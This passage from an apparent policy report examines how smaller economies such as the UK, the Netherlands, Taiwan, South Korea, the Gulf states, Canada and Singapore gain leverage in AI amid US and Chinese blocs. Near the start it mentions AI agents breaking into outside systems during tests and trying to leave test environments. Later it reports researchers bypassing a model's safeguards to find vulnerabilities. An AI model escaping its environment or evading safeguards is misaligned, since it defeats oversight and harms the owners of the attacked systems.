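In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, and British law did not require the developers to tell the government. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had called the lack of incident reporting a concerning gap in Britain's plans. It pointed to aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate reports of failures.

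Narayan responded in his October speech that the government would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, after two pilots that dealt with more than 1,000 of them. It would prepare procedures for containing rogue AI agents and helping the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. It would also examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A near miss might be an agent that tries to leave its test environment but is stopped by a filter. These cases are useful because they reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but companies have little reason to volunteer them.

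Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She also warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident.

The government's main measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, supports her concern. It will require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's late-November release *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not unless ministers add a separate duty. The EU's AI Act already puts such a duty on developers of the most powerful models.

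*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers are also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. These powers would let ministers block a dangerous model in Britain, but would not give AISI access to the model beforehand.

### The statement with Norway

Britain has also looked for partners outside the United States. On 12 November 2026 Narayan and Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement of intent in Oslo. AISI and its partner AI Norway will share good practice in testing and knowledge about the risks of advanced models. The two governments will also explore hosting national computing in each other's commercial data centres, trying out new chips from either country and developing AI for defence.

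Norway has plentiful hydropower, while British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world. AISI has testing experience that Norway, with under six million people, would struggle to build alone. But the ministers committed only to "explore" these areas. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no legal rights or obligations and includes no funding or deadlines. Neither country has a frontier developer, so the partnership cannot replace access to American models. It could still make British testing more useful, because a second government could act on AISI's methods and findings.

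### Influence beyond Britain's size

Those who consider the specialisation a success argue that Britain acquired scarce expertise that other governments wanted. The blogger tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, writes that AISI has become a trusted partner to AI developers and urges Britain to make similar early bets. Inspect is good evidence for this view, because the developers of a widely used testing tool influence what others measure. The American government has also run joint tests with AISI, although it could easily have afforded a larger institute of its own.

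AISI's clearest influence is on its own government. At the end of November its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, repeated its conclusion to a committee of MPs and said he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Few governments have technical staff who could base such a warning on their own tests.

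Influence abroad is harder to show. Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" in AI, but Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes that the White House request in September undermined this. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" the same week. AISI can usefully supply facts to governments that already want to act, but there is little sign that it has persuaded others to.

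### Goodwill and income

Sceptics doubt that model testing gives Britain much bargaining power. AISI has several substitutes, including the American testing body, non-profit groups such as METR, and the developers' own teams. Its staff would be hard to replace quickly, but a developer that lost their help could still release its model on time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Withholding AISI's services would hurt Britain more than anyone else, so it cannot threaten to do so as Taiwan could with chips.

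Testing also brings in little money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the ecosystem around AISI and the Bletchley summit with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. These figures are too high for that ecosystem, because they come from a 2024 government study of the whole assurance industry. The study counted 524 companies, of which only 84 specialised in AI assurance.

Forecasts for the industry also vary too much to be a basis for policy. The 2024 study expected it to be worth about £6.5 billion by 2035, which implies growth of about 19% a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a later government estimate of nearly £20 billion by 2030, which would require growth of about 65% a year. Demand would probably reach that scale only if laws or insurers required independent checks. Britain has no such law for AI in general, and much of the work that EU rules create may go to European firms.

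The sceptics are right about bargaining power and income, but they may expect too much of a £66 million institute. It gives Britain early warning of what new models can do to its banks and hospitals, which would be worth the money even if no other country listened. However, the warning can stop when a foreign government objects.

A law could remove some of this weakness. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government should keep Labour's 2024 promise. A model is much more capable when it works as an agent with tools and network access than when it only answers questions, so the law would have to specify which version it covers, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out.

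The larger difficulty is that the British market is small. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most developers would probably accept it if the tests were quick and confidential. But a developer that found them too slow could release its model elsewhere first, as Meta has done with some products before bringing them to the EU. The law would also not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which was never on sale in Britain.

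## Suppliers of chips, energy and research among the smaller economies

Other governments value Britain's testing institute but could manage without it. By contrast, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea sell hardware that no large AI developer could do without for long. The Gulf states offer sites, electricity and money for data centres, while Canada and Singapore rely more on research, skilled people and standards. All of them gain something from AI, but few have used their position to make another government change its plans.

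### Dutch lithography machines

Chipmakers build circuits in layers on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the factory etches the pattern into the material below. Light with a shorter wavelength draws finer lines. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and makes most of the DUV ones.

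A factory without EUV can expose the same layer several times on a DUV machine, which is how China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, produces Huawei's AI processors. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, each working chip uses about twice as much factory capacity.

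ASML would be very hard to replace. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives sales of €32.7 billion, research spending of €4.7 billion and 5,100 suppliers, and a competitor would have to reproduce much of that supplier network as well as the lithography machines. One supplier, the German company Zeiss, makes the lenses and mirrors, so Germany also has some control over the supply of the machines.

Customers also depend on ASML after buying a machine. Maintenance and upgrades earned the company €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing its machines there.

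### How American rules reach machines built abroad

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. Under American pressure, it has barred EUV sales to China since 2019 and restricted sales of the best DUV machines since 2023.

The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The rule can cover Dutch lithography machines because they contain many chips, and nearly every chip factory uses some American tools. A company that ignored the rule could lose its American parts, software and customers. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the result as "de facto compliance" by other countries.

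In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued new versions of its rule for chipmaking equipment. These exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar controls, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption is some evidence of Dutch bargaining power, because the Netherlands kept formal control over its exports, though it had to use that control largely as the US government wanted.

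The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would weaken this arrangement. It would extend the controls to most other DUV machines and give allies a deadline to adopt the same restrictions. If they did not, the United States would impose its own rules on their companies. UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* gives the deadline as 150 days, while Hindustan Times gives eight months, perhaps because they describe different versions of the bill.

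In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over a US bill to curb ASML's sales (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The European Commission also opposed the bill, but in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). They softened one provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban on doing so. Dutch objections may have helped, but American toolmakers such as Applied Materials also sell heavily to China and had the same reason to object.

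The new controls would cost ASML less than they would have a year earlier, because China's share of its revenue has fallen from about a third in 2025 to about a fifth in 2026. The longer-term risk to ASML is that China learns to manage without its machines. Chinese toolmakers now win more than a quarter of their home market, up from less than a tenth in 2021, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein reported in Hindustan Times.

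### Taiwanese chip fabrication

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies design. Its share of the world foundry market rose from 64.4% in 2024 (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026) to a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Its customers have therefore become more dependent on it while their governments were trying to spread production. These figures cover all foundry-made chips, including simple ones for cars and televisions, and TSMC's share of leading AI chips is higher.

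TSMC's nearest competitors, Samsung and SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's most advanced lines were also full, so a customer that wanted to leave would have had to find a rival with both the skill and the spare capacity. Catching up is expensive. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is about three times the sales of Samsung's foundry in all of 2025.

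Taiwan's government has tried using chips as a threat. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office under Chinese pressure. It suspended the restrictions two days later, when South Africa offered talks. Such a threat can bring a government to negotiate, but South Africa is a small customer that could not retaliate much.

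In January 2026 the United States agreed to cut its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion there. Taiwan won this concession partly by moving production abroad. TSMC also relies on ASML's machines and American tools, and foreign investors own most of its shares.

### South Korean high-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data, which would leave much of the processor idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory chips, linking them with thousands of tiny vertical connections and placing the stack beside the processor.

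South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, gives SK hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may have taken the lead since. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, based on regional export statistics.

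Buyers can switch between the two Korean companies and Micron more easily than they can leave TSMC, but not while all three are short of capacity. According to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), SK hynix says demand for HBM is twice what it can supply and customers have reserved its capacity until 2029. Its long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so some of these reservations are probably less formal commitments. The shortage has been very profitable for SK hynix, which made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter, more than seven times as much as a year earlier.

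China is the most likely source of new competition. In the third quarter of 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies had 9% of the market for DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But the market tracker Counterpoint expects that share to fall as the Korean companies ship more of their newest HBM.

South Korea's government does not fully control who buys this memory. The American rule of December 2024 also covers HBM made abroad, as the law firm Thompson Hine explains, so Samsung and SK hynix need American permission to sell advanced HBM to China. Both also need American approval to send new equipment to their factories there. There is little public evidence that the government has used memory to win concessions. That would be difficult because of the American rules and because the companies sign the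 contracts themselves.

### South Korea's attempt to build its own models

South Korea also wants its own general-purpose models, which makes it a good test of whether a specialised economy can afford to compete more broadly. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build them, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to spend about 530 billion won ($400 million), mostly on computing, data and staff for the teams, and to eliminate the weakest in stages until two remained. The goal was for their models to reach 95% of the performance of the best foreign ones.

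The first review, in January 2026, eliminated two teams. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, with LG ranked first. NC AI scored too low, and Naver, one of the country's most experienced developers, was eliminated because part of its model came from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry put independence ahead of using the best available parts. That choice makes sense if the aim is to keep AI systems working when foreign suppliers withdraw, but it makes the 95% target harder to reach.

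South Korea ranked third on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025. That is a good result for the money, and the competition gave several companies experience training large models. But none of their models is at the frontier, and foreign users can get stronger open-weight models from China.

SK hynix made the equivalent of the programme's whole budget in about 14 hours during the third quarter. Diversifying on this small scale does not weaken a successful speciality, but it is little evidence of whether South Korea could afford to compete at the frontier. The programme and the memory business are also only loosely connected. SK Telecom belongs to the same group as SK hynix, but having a sister company that makes memory gives a developer no obvious advantage in training a model.

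### Why data centres go to the Gulf

Countries that host data centres offer one or more of electricity, land, money and a cool climate. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which operators have to remove. If cooling and other overheads add 10% to electricity use in a cold country and 40% in a hot one, for example, a site with 100 megawatts of computers needs 110 megawatts in the cold country and 140 in the hot one. Chatham House lists Sweden, Finland and Canada among the countries with this climate advantage, while the Gulf states can make up for their hot climate with cheap fossil fuel.

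Cheap power is only a modest advantage for a country trying to attract data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion by common industry estimates, mostly for chips that go out of date within several years. Running it all year takes about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of four cents per kilowatt-hour saves about $350 million a year, or 0.7% of the construction cost. Developers often care more about how soon they can get the power. Gulf governments can find land and power quickly, and their sovereign wealth funds can help pay for construction.

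The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, with a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that includes the one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. The country's main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the Emirati government promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those built in the UAE. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company called Humain in 2025. It aims for about six gigawatts of capacity by 2034 and has agreed to build a 500-megawatt centre for Elon Musk's xAI. Most of this is still only planned.

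Both countries need American licences for the chips, so the US government can decide how fast the campuses fill up. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would use roughly 70 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power planned for the OpenAI cluster.

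### What a host controls

A host government can tax a data centre, inspect it or cut off its power. It could even seize the building, though nobody would then supply it with new chips. It has much less control over the data centre from day to day. OpenAI can keep its model weights encrypted and decide which customers get which model, and the American rule of November 2026 limits how much computing a data centre can offer to Chinese companies. According to Eastland, Nvidia said in December that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use software that lets American officials audit where Nvidia's chips are.

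Hosts have more freedom with open-weight models. Humain built its September platform on an open model, which its Chinese developer cannot switch off. Saudi Arabia depends on the United States for chips, but it can choose among models from several countries if it has enough chips to run them.

Chatham House thinks energy may offer middle powers their greatest potential leverage in AI. That seems too optimistic for most countries that host data centres, because many others have cheap power or cold weather and compete for the same projects. An American company that lost a planned site in the Gulf could build in Texas or Norway, perhaps a year or two later. Losing a gigawatt of data centres already in operation would hurt it much more, so a host's position should improve as its centres open. The UAE has already obtained chips and favourable terms from Washington, but in return it had to offer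 investment and give up Chinese suppliers.

### Canada's research and its foreign buyers

Canadian universities produced some of the ideas behind modern AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at Toronto built AlexNet, which showed how much better neural networks could recognise images when trained on graphics chips. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal helped develop attention, a method all leading chatbots now use to weigh which words in a text matter most to each other.

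American companies captured much of the commercial value of Canadian AI research by buying Canadian research companies and recruiting Canadian-trained researchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Google bought the start-up that Hinton and his students founded, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. In 2020 the American software company ServiceNow bought Element AI, a Montreal company once presented as a national champion. A study of 2015 and 2016 graduates of three leading Canadian universities found that about two-thirds of the software engineers had gone to work abroad. The share may be lower now that fewer people are moving to the United States.

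Research gives a country little bargaining power even if its scientists stay, because they publish their results and anyone can use them without paying. Canada, for example, could not have withheld AlexNet from Google. Its institutes mainly attract students, companies and investment, which helps the economy but gives the government nothing to withhold from other countries.

This helps explain why the government now talks about control. Its AI for All strategy, from June 2026, aims to build Canadian-controlled infrastructure, expand domestic companies and spread the use of AI. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke about Canada's digital sovereignty in AI at Mila, one of the three institutes that the 2017 strategy funded. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, says the country does not want to rely on American cloud companies.

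The sums involved make sovereign computing difficult for Canada. The government has committed C$2 billion to it, while Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on a single data centre in Alberta. Ottawa gave the Toronto model developer Cohere C$240 million for computing, but the data centre it was to use belongs to an American company, CoreWeave. Publicly owned computers would be harder for a foreign government to restrict, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they would be smaller and probably more expensive than rented ones, and would take money away from helping Canadian companies use AI.

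### Singapore's chosen niches

Singapore has far less land, energy and research history than Canada. It paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity. Its government has concentrated on training people and on specialised uses of AI, such as finance and urban planning. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, also highlights Singapore's work on safety, standards and testing, and presents the country as a model for a well-rounded strategy with limited resources. Most of the policies it covers, the study adds, are too new to evaluate.

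Singapore's main language model, SEA-LION, covers Southeast Asian languages that larger developers neglect. Its developers have adapted open models from Google and Alibaba, which costs far less than training one from scratch. They could switch to another base model if either company stopped releasing its weights.

Singapore's loss of talent is less obvious than Canada's because foreign companies come to Singapore to hire. Its bigger weakness is foreign ownership. Nvidia's large sales through Singapore are revenue for an American company, and the Commerce Department's licensing rule of November 2026 treats Singapore like its neighbours, with no exemption for its good reputation on standards.

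### Which countries have shown bargaining power

A country has shown bargaining power if another government made a concession because the country could withhold what it sells. By this test, Taiwan has the clearest record and the Netherlands a more limited one. The UAE's case is arguable, because Washington may have valued Emirati money more than Emirati sites. South Korea probably has more power than it has used. Saudi Arabia, Canada and Singapore have so far offered plans, reputation or good policy, which have not clearly forced a concession.

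| | What it sells | Who depends on it | Time to replace it | Who else has control | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | All makers of advanced chips | Many years for EUV | United States, Germany | Shown, but limited: exemption from a 2024 American rule |
| Taiwan | Chip fabrication | Nvidia, Apple, cloud companies | Several years | United States, ASML, foreign shareholders | Shown: talks with South Africa, lower American tariff |
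| South Korea (memory) | HBM and other memory | Designers of AI chips | Years, during the shortage | United States | Probably large, but little used |
| South Korea (models) | General-purpose models | Mostly Korean users | Months, with an open-weight model | Foreign chip suppliers | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Power, sites, investment | OpenAI and its partners | One or two years | United States, chip and model owners | Arguable: chips in return for investment |
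| Saudi Arabia | Power, sites, investment | xAI and others, mostly in future | Short, as few sites are open | United States, chip and model owners | Mostly claimed |
| Canada | Research, graduates, sites | American employers, loosely | Research is free to use | American employers and owners | Claimed |
| Singapore | Standards, applied AI, a regional base | Companies in Southeast Asia | Probably months to a few years | United States, foreign companies | None shown |

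## How the American and Chinese blocs limit smaller economies' choices

The US and Chinese governments can both withhold things that smaller economies use every day, and most of those economies have little they could withhold in return. Until 2026 the obvious example was chips, but that June the US government cut foreigners off from two AI models in a single evening. Each of the two governments also leads a group of countries interested in AI, and American officials have begun to argue that no country should belong to both.

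### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, the company received an order from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

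The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

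Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but he gave no details (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability that an adversary could have got from a Chinese model.

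The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, but left Fable blocked (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had built a filter against the reported technique and promised the government earlier access to new models, a share of its computing power and staff for joint research.

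It is still unclear whether the order was lawful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. The export rules cover releasing technology to foreigners, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. The department wrote in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

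Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign hospital or bank therefore has no published standard for judging whether the model it uses might be next.

### From dependence to pressure

An embargo on hosted models takes effect much faster than one on chips. Chips and downloaded models that a customer already has keep working after a ban, but each request to Fable goes to computers that Anthropic controls or rents, so access can end the same day.

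A country that depends on a foreign supplier comes under pressure when the supplier's government wants something from it. When the US government curbed access to Anthropic's AI in June, it was targeting adversaries and wanted nothing from its allies. But allies were affected too, and learned what they could lose if the US later made demands. The UK asked for an exemption and the US refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

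G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. President Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. But he evidently still wanted the most advanced models, because he also led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to them (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney took the episode as proof that relying on a few models leaves countries vulnerable.

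France had the most concrete response. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that civil servants would get a tool based on Mistral's models, and that the French company ChapsVision would replace America's Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir says its contract is still in force (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). Governments rarely choose such suppliers in four days, so France probably already had these plans and used the order as an occasion to announce them.

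The order also made American AI harder to sell. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the order undercuts the administration's effort to export the American AI stack. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). No one has yet published figures showing that customers switched because of the June order.

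### Pax Silica

Washington's grouping predates the order. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) from ITIF, an American technology think tank. The EU joined in late June after France had at first opposed it, Brookings reports. European anger over the Anthropic order did not stop the EU from joining within about two weeks of it.

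The declaration is not binding. Members agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and the US government hopes to draw them into joint projects and shared export controls that reduce their reliance on China. In return they get access to investment opportunities in AI-related projects.

Membership does not guarantee access to American technology. The June order applied to the citizens of all other members, and the November chip licensing rule covers Singapore, a founding member.

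A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories by late June. They commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)), but the commitment is largely symbolic.

The Philippines, one of the poorer members of Pax Silica, joined in April 2026 and hopes to gain a manufacturing hub. It has offered a 4,000-acre site for the hub in New Clark City, north of Manila. The hub would be the first that any member builds under Pax Silica, and would process nickel and other minerals into materials for chips and AI hardware. The Philippine ambassador in Washington says no data centre will go there (Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026)). Trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo believes membership lets the country "finally monetize" its reputation as a trustworthy partner.

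Diwa Guinigundo, a former central bank official, worries that the Philippines will remain at the low-value end of production. In Daily Tribune's *Guinigundo urges Philippine terms in Pax Silica deal* (2026), he asks for technology transfer, work for local suppliers, open contracts and measurable increases in the value added at home. He thinks Pax Silica's growing membership should make Manila more confident in negotiating, but it could also weaken Manila's position by giving American investors more places to build.

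The Philippines missed an expected signing of the hub's framework agreement in November, and its Board of Investments then expected a signing by the end of the year, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). The government plans to submit a bill on the hub to Congress. Campaigners object that the hub could displace farming and fishing communities.

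### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's grouping is a formal international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Its stated aims of promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair commit members to very little.

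The organisation has since grown to 38 founding members by the Chinese foreign ministry's count, and China's legislature has ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a ministry briefing. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives the same number and reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November. Members are supposed to exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and training. Iran, which joined in August, used the first summit in Beijing to ask for affordable access to models and computing power (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*), but WAICO has not yet published a budget or a programme that would provide it.

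No G7 or EU country had joined Waico by the autumn. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the body can still shape how people use AI without any authority over governments. In October China invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az, and in November its ambassador in Washington invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). The invitation to the United States was mostly for show, but the earlier one was awkward for the Commission, which had to brief national experts on it a few months after joining Pax Silica.

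According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Washington offers investment and shared controls, while Beijing offers downloadable models. A country does not have to join WAICO to download a Chinese model or receive Chinese money. Business Standard cites the research group AidData, which found Chinese state grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, about twice WAICO's membership. Joining probably gives a country a voice in setting standards and some goodwill in Beijing, with drawbacks that depend on how the United States reacts.

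Chinese officials are also considering limits on overseas access to some of the country's best models, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Such limits would leave foreign users with older models that become more outdated over time.

### The draft letter on exclusivity

That August Reuters report was mainly about a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, officials wrote that the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment whose members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", without naming China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

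By October the department was telling reporters that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision of superintelligence (Business Standard). This is looser than the draft, which ruled out membership itself. The department might now accept a country that signed WAICO's agreement but did nothing further, and might object to a large joint project with China even by a country that had not signed. It did not say who would judge whether a country's engagement was substantive, or what the country would lose if it was.

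Brookings warns that officials could also use the draft's wording against a joint European, Japanese and Korean effort, because an initiative could be "duplicative" without any Chinese involvement. The October statement makes that reading a little less likely because it refers to a competing vision, but Washington could decide that European "tech sovereignty" is such a vision.

### Hedging between the two

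Kazakhstan is the clearest test of whether the United States will accept a partner that also joins China's grouping. In August it was the only country known to have joined both. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later for the WAICO signing. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for what it calls a data centre valley. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that the country is nonetheless in a "very precarious spot". Its minerals give Washington a reason to tolerate its double membership, but its data centres need American chips, which it could not replace with Chinese ones in any quantity.

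Indonesia also wants to use both sides. It joined WAICO, and Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, says it should be able to belong to both and choose the best system. Like Kazakhstan, it has something to sell, in its case nickel and copper. Even so, both Indonesia and Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, came under the American chip licensing rule in November. Singapore has said it is considering joining WAICO as well.

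Saudi Arabia hedges between the blocs through its state-backed company Humain, which runs a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model and buys its chips from Nvidia. But Humain needs American licences to buy more chips. The US government could make a licence depend on which models run on the chips, much as G42 had to give up Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested.

**Japan** is a founding member of Pax Silica and does not plan to balance between the two governments. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, still expects it not to reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", though this is not a published rule. A retailer, for example, could then use a Chinese model to draft product descriptions, but a ministry could not use one for defence planning. This would save money and keep some engineers familiar with an alternative, but a model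 chosen for harmless paperwork may later be used for customer records.

These hedging strategies protect a country's access to AI models much better than its access to the chips it needs to expand its data centres. Switching models can take only weeks and the weights may be free, but American chips have no comparable substitute. Hedging also works best while neither side enforces exclusivity. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Beijing needs to court other countries more than Washington does, because Washington already has a network of allies, and that this gives power to "swing countries". By the same reasoning, a firm American ally gets less attention from either side.

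### The Canada-EU alliance

Some smaller economies would rather build a group of their own. Before the June order, Carney had called for a coalition in which the UK, Canada, European countries, Japan and South Korea would share computing and use their companies' positions in the supply chain as leverage. In late October 2026 he met Ursula von der Leyen in Montreal to start a smaller "Alliance for the Future", with Canada and the EU at its core and room for other countries.

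The AI content of the alliance between the EU and Canada is modest. The two sides planned an agreement that would give Canadian companies and researchers access to Europe's network of 12 supercomputers, according to Arab News. Carney also announced up to C$1.6 billion ($1.1 billion) for Cohere, the Toronto model developer, which would invest at least C$1.7 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada. Cohere had announced in April that it would merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, so the money also supports a partly European company. The wider alliance covers trade, defence and critical minerals. EU imports of Canadian critical raw materials rose 62% in 2025 to €3.3 billion.

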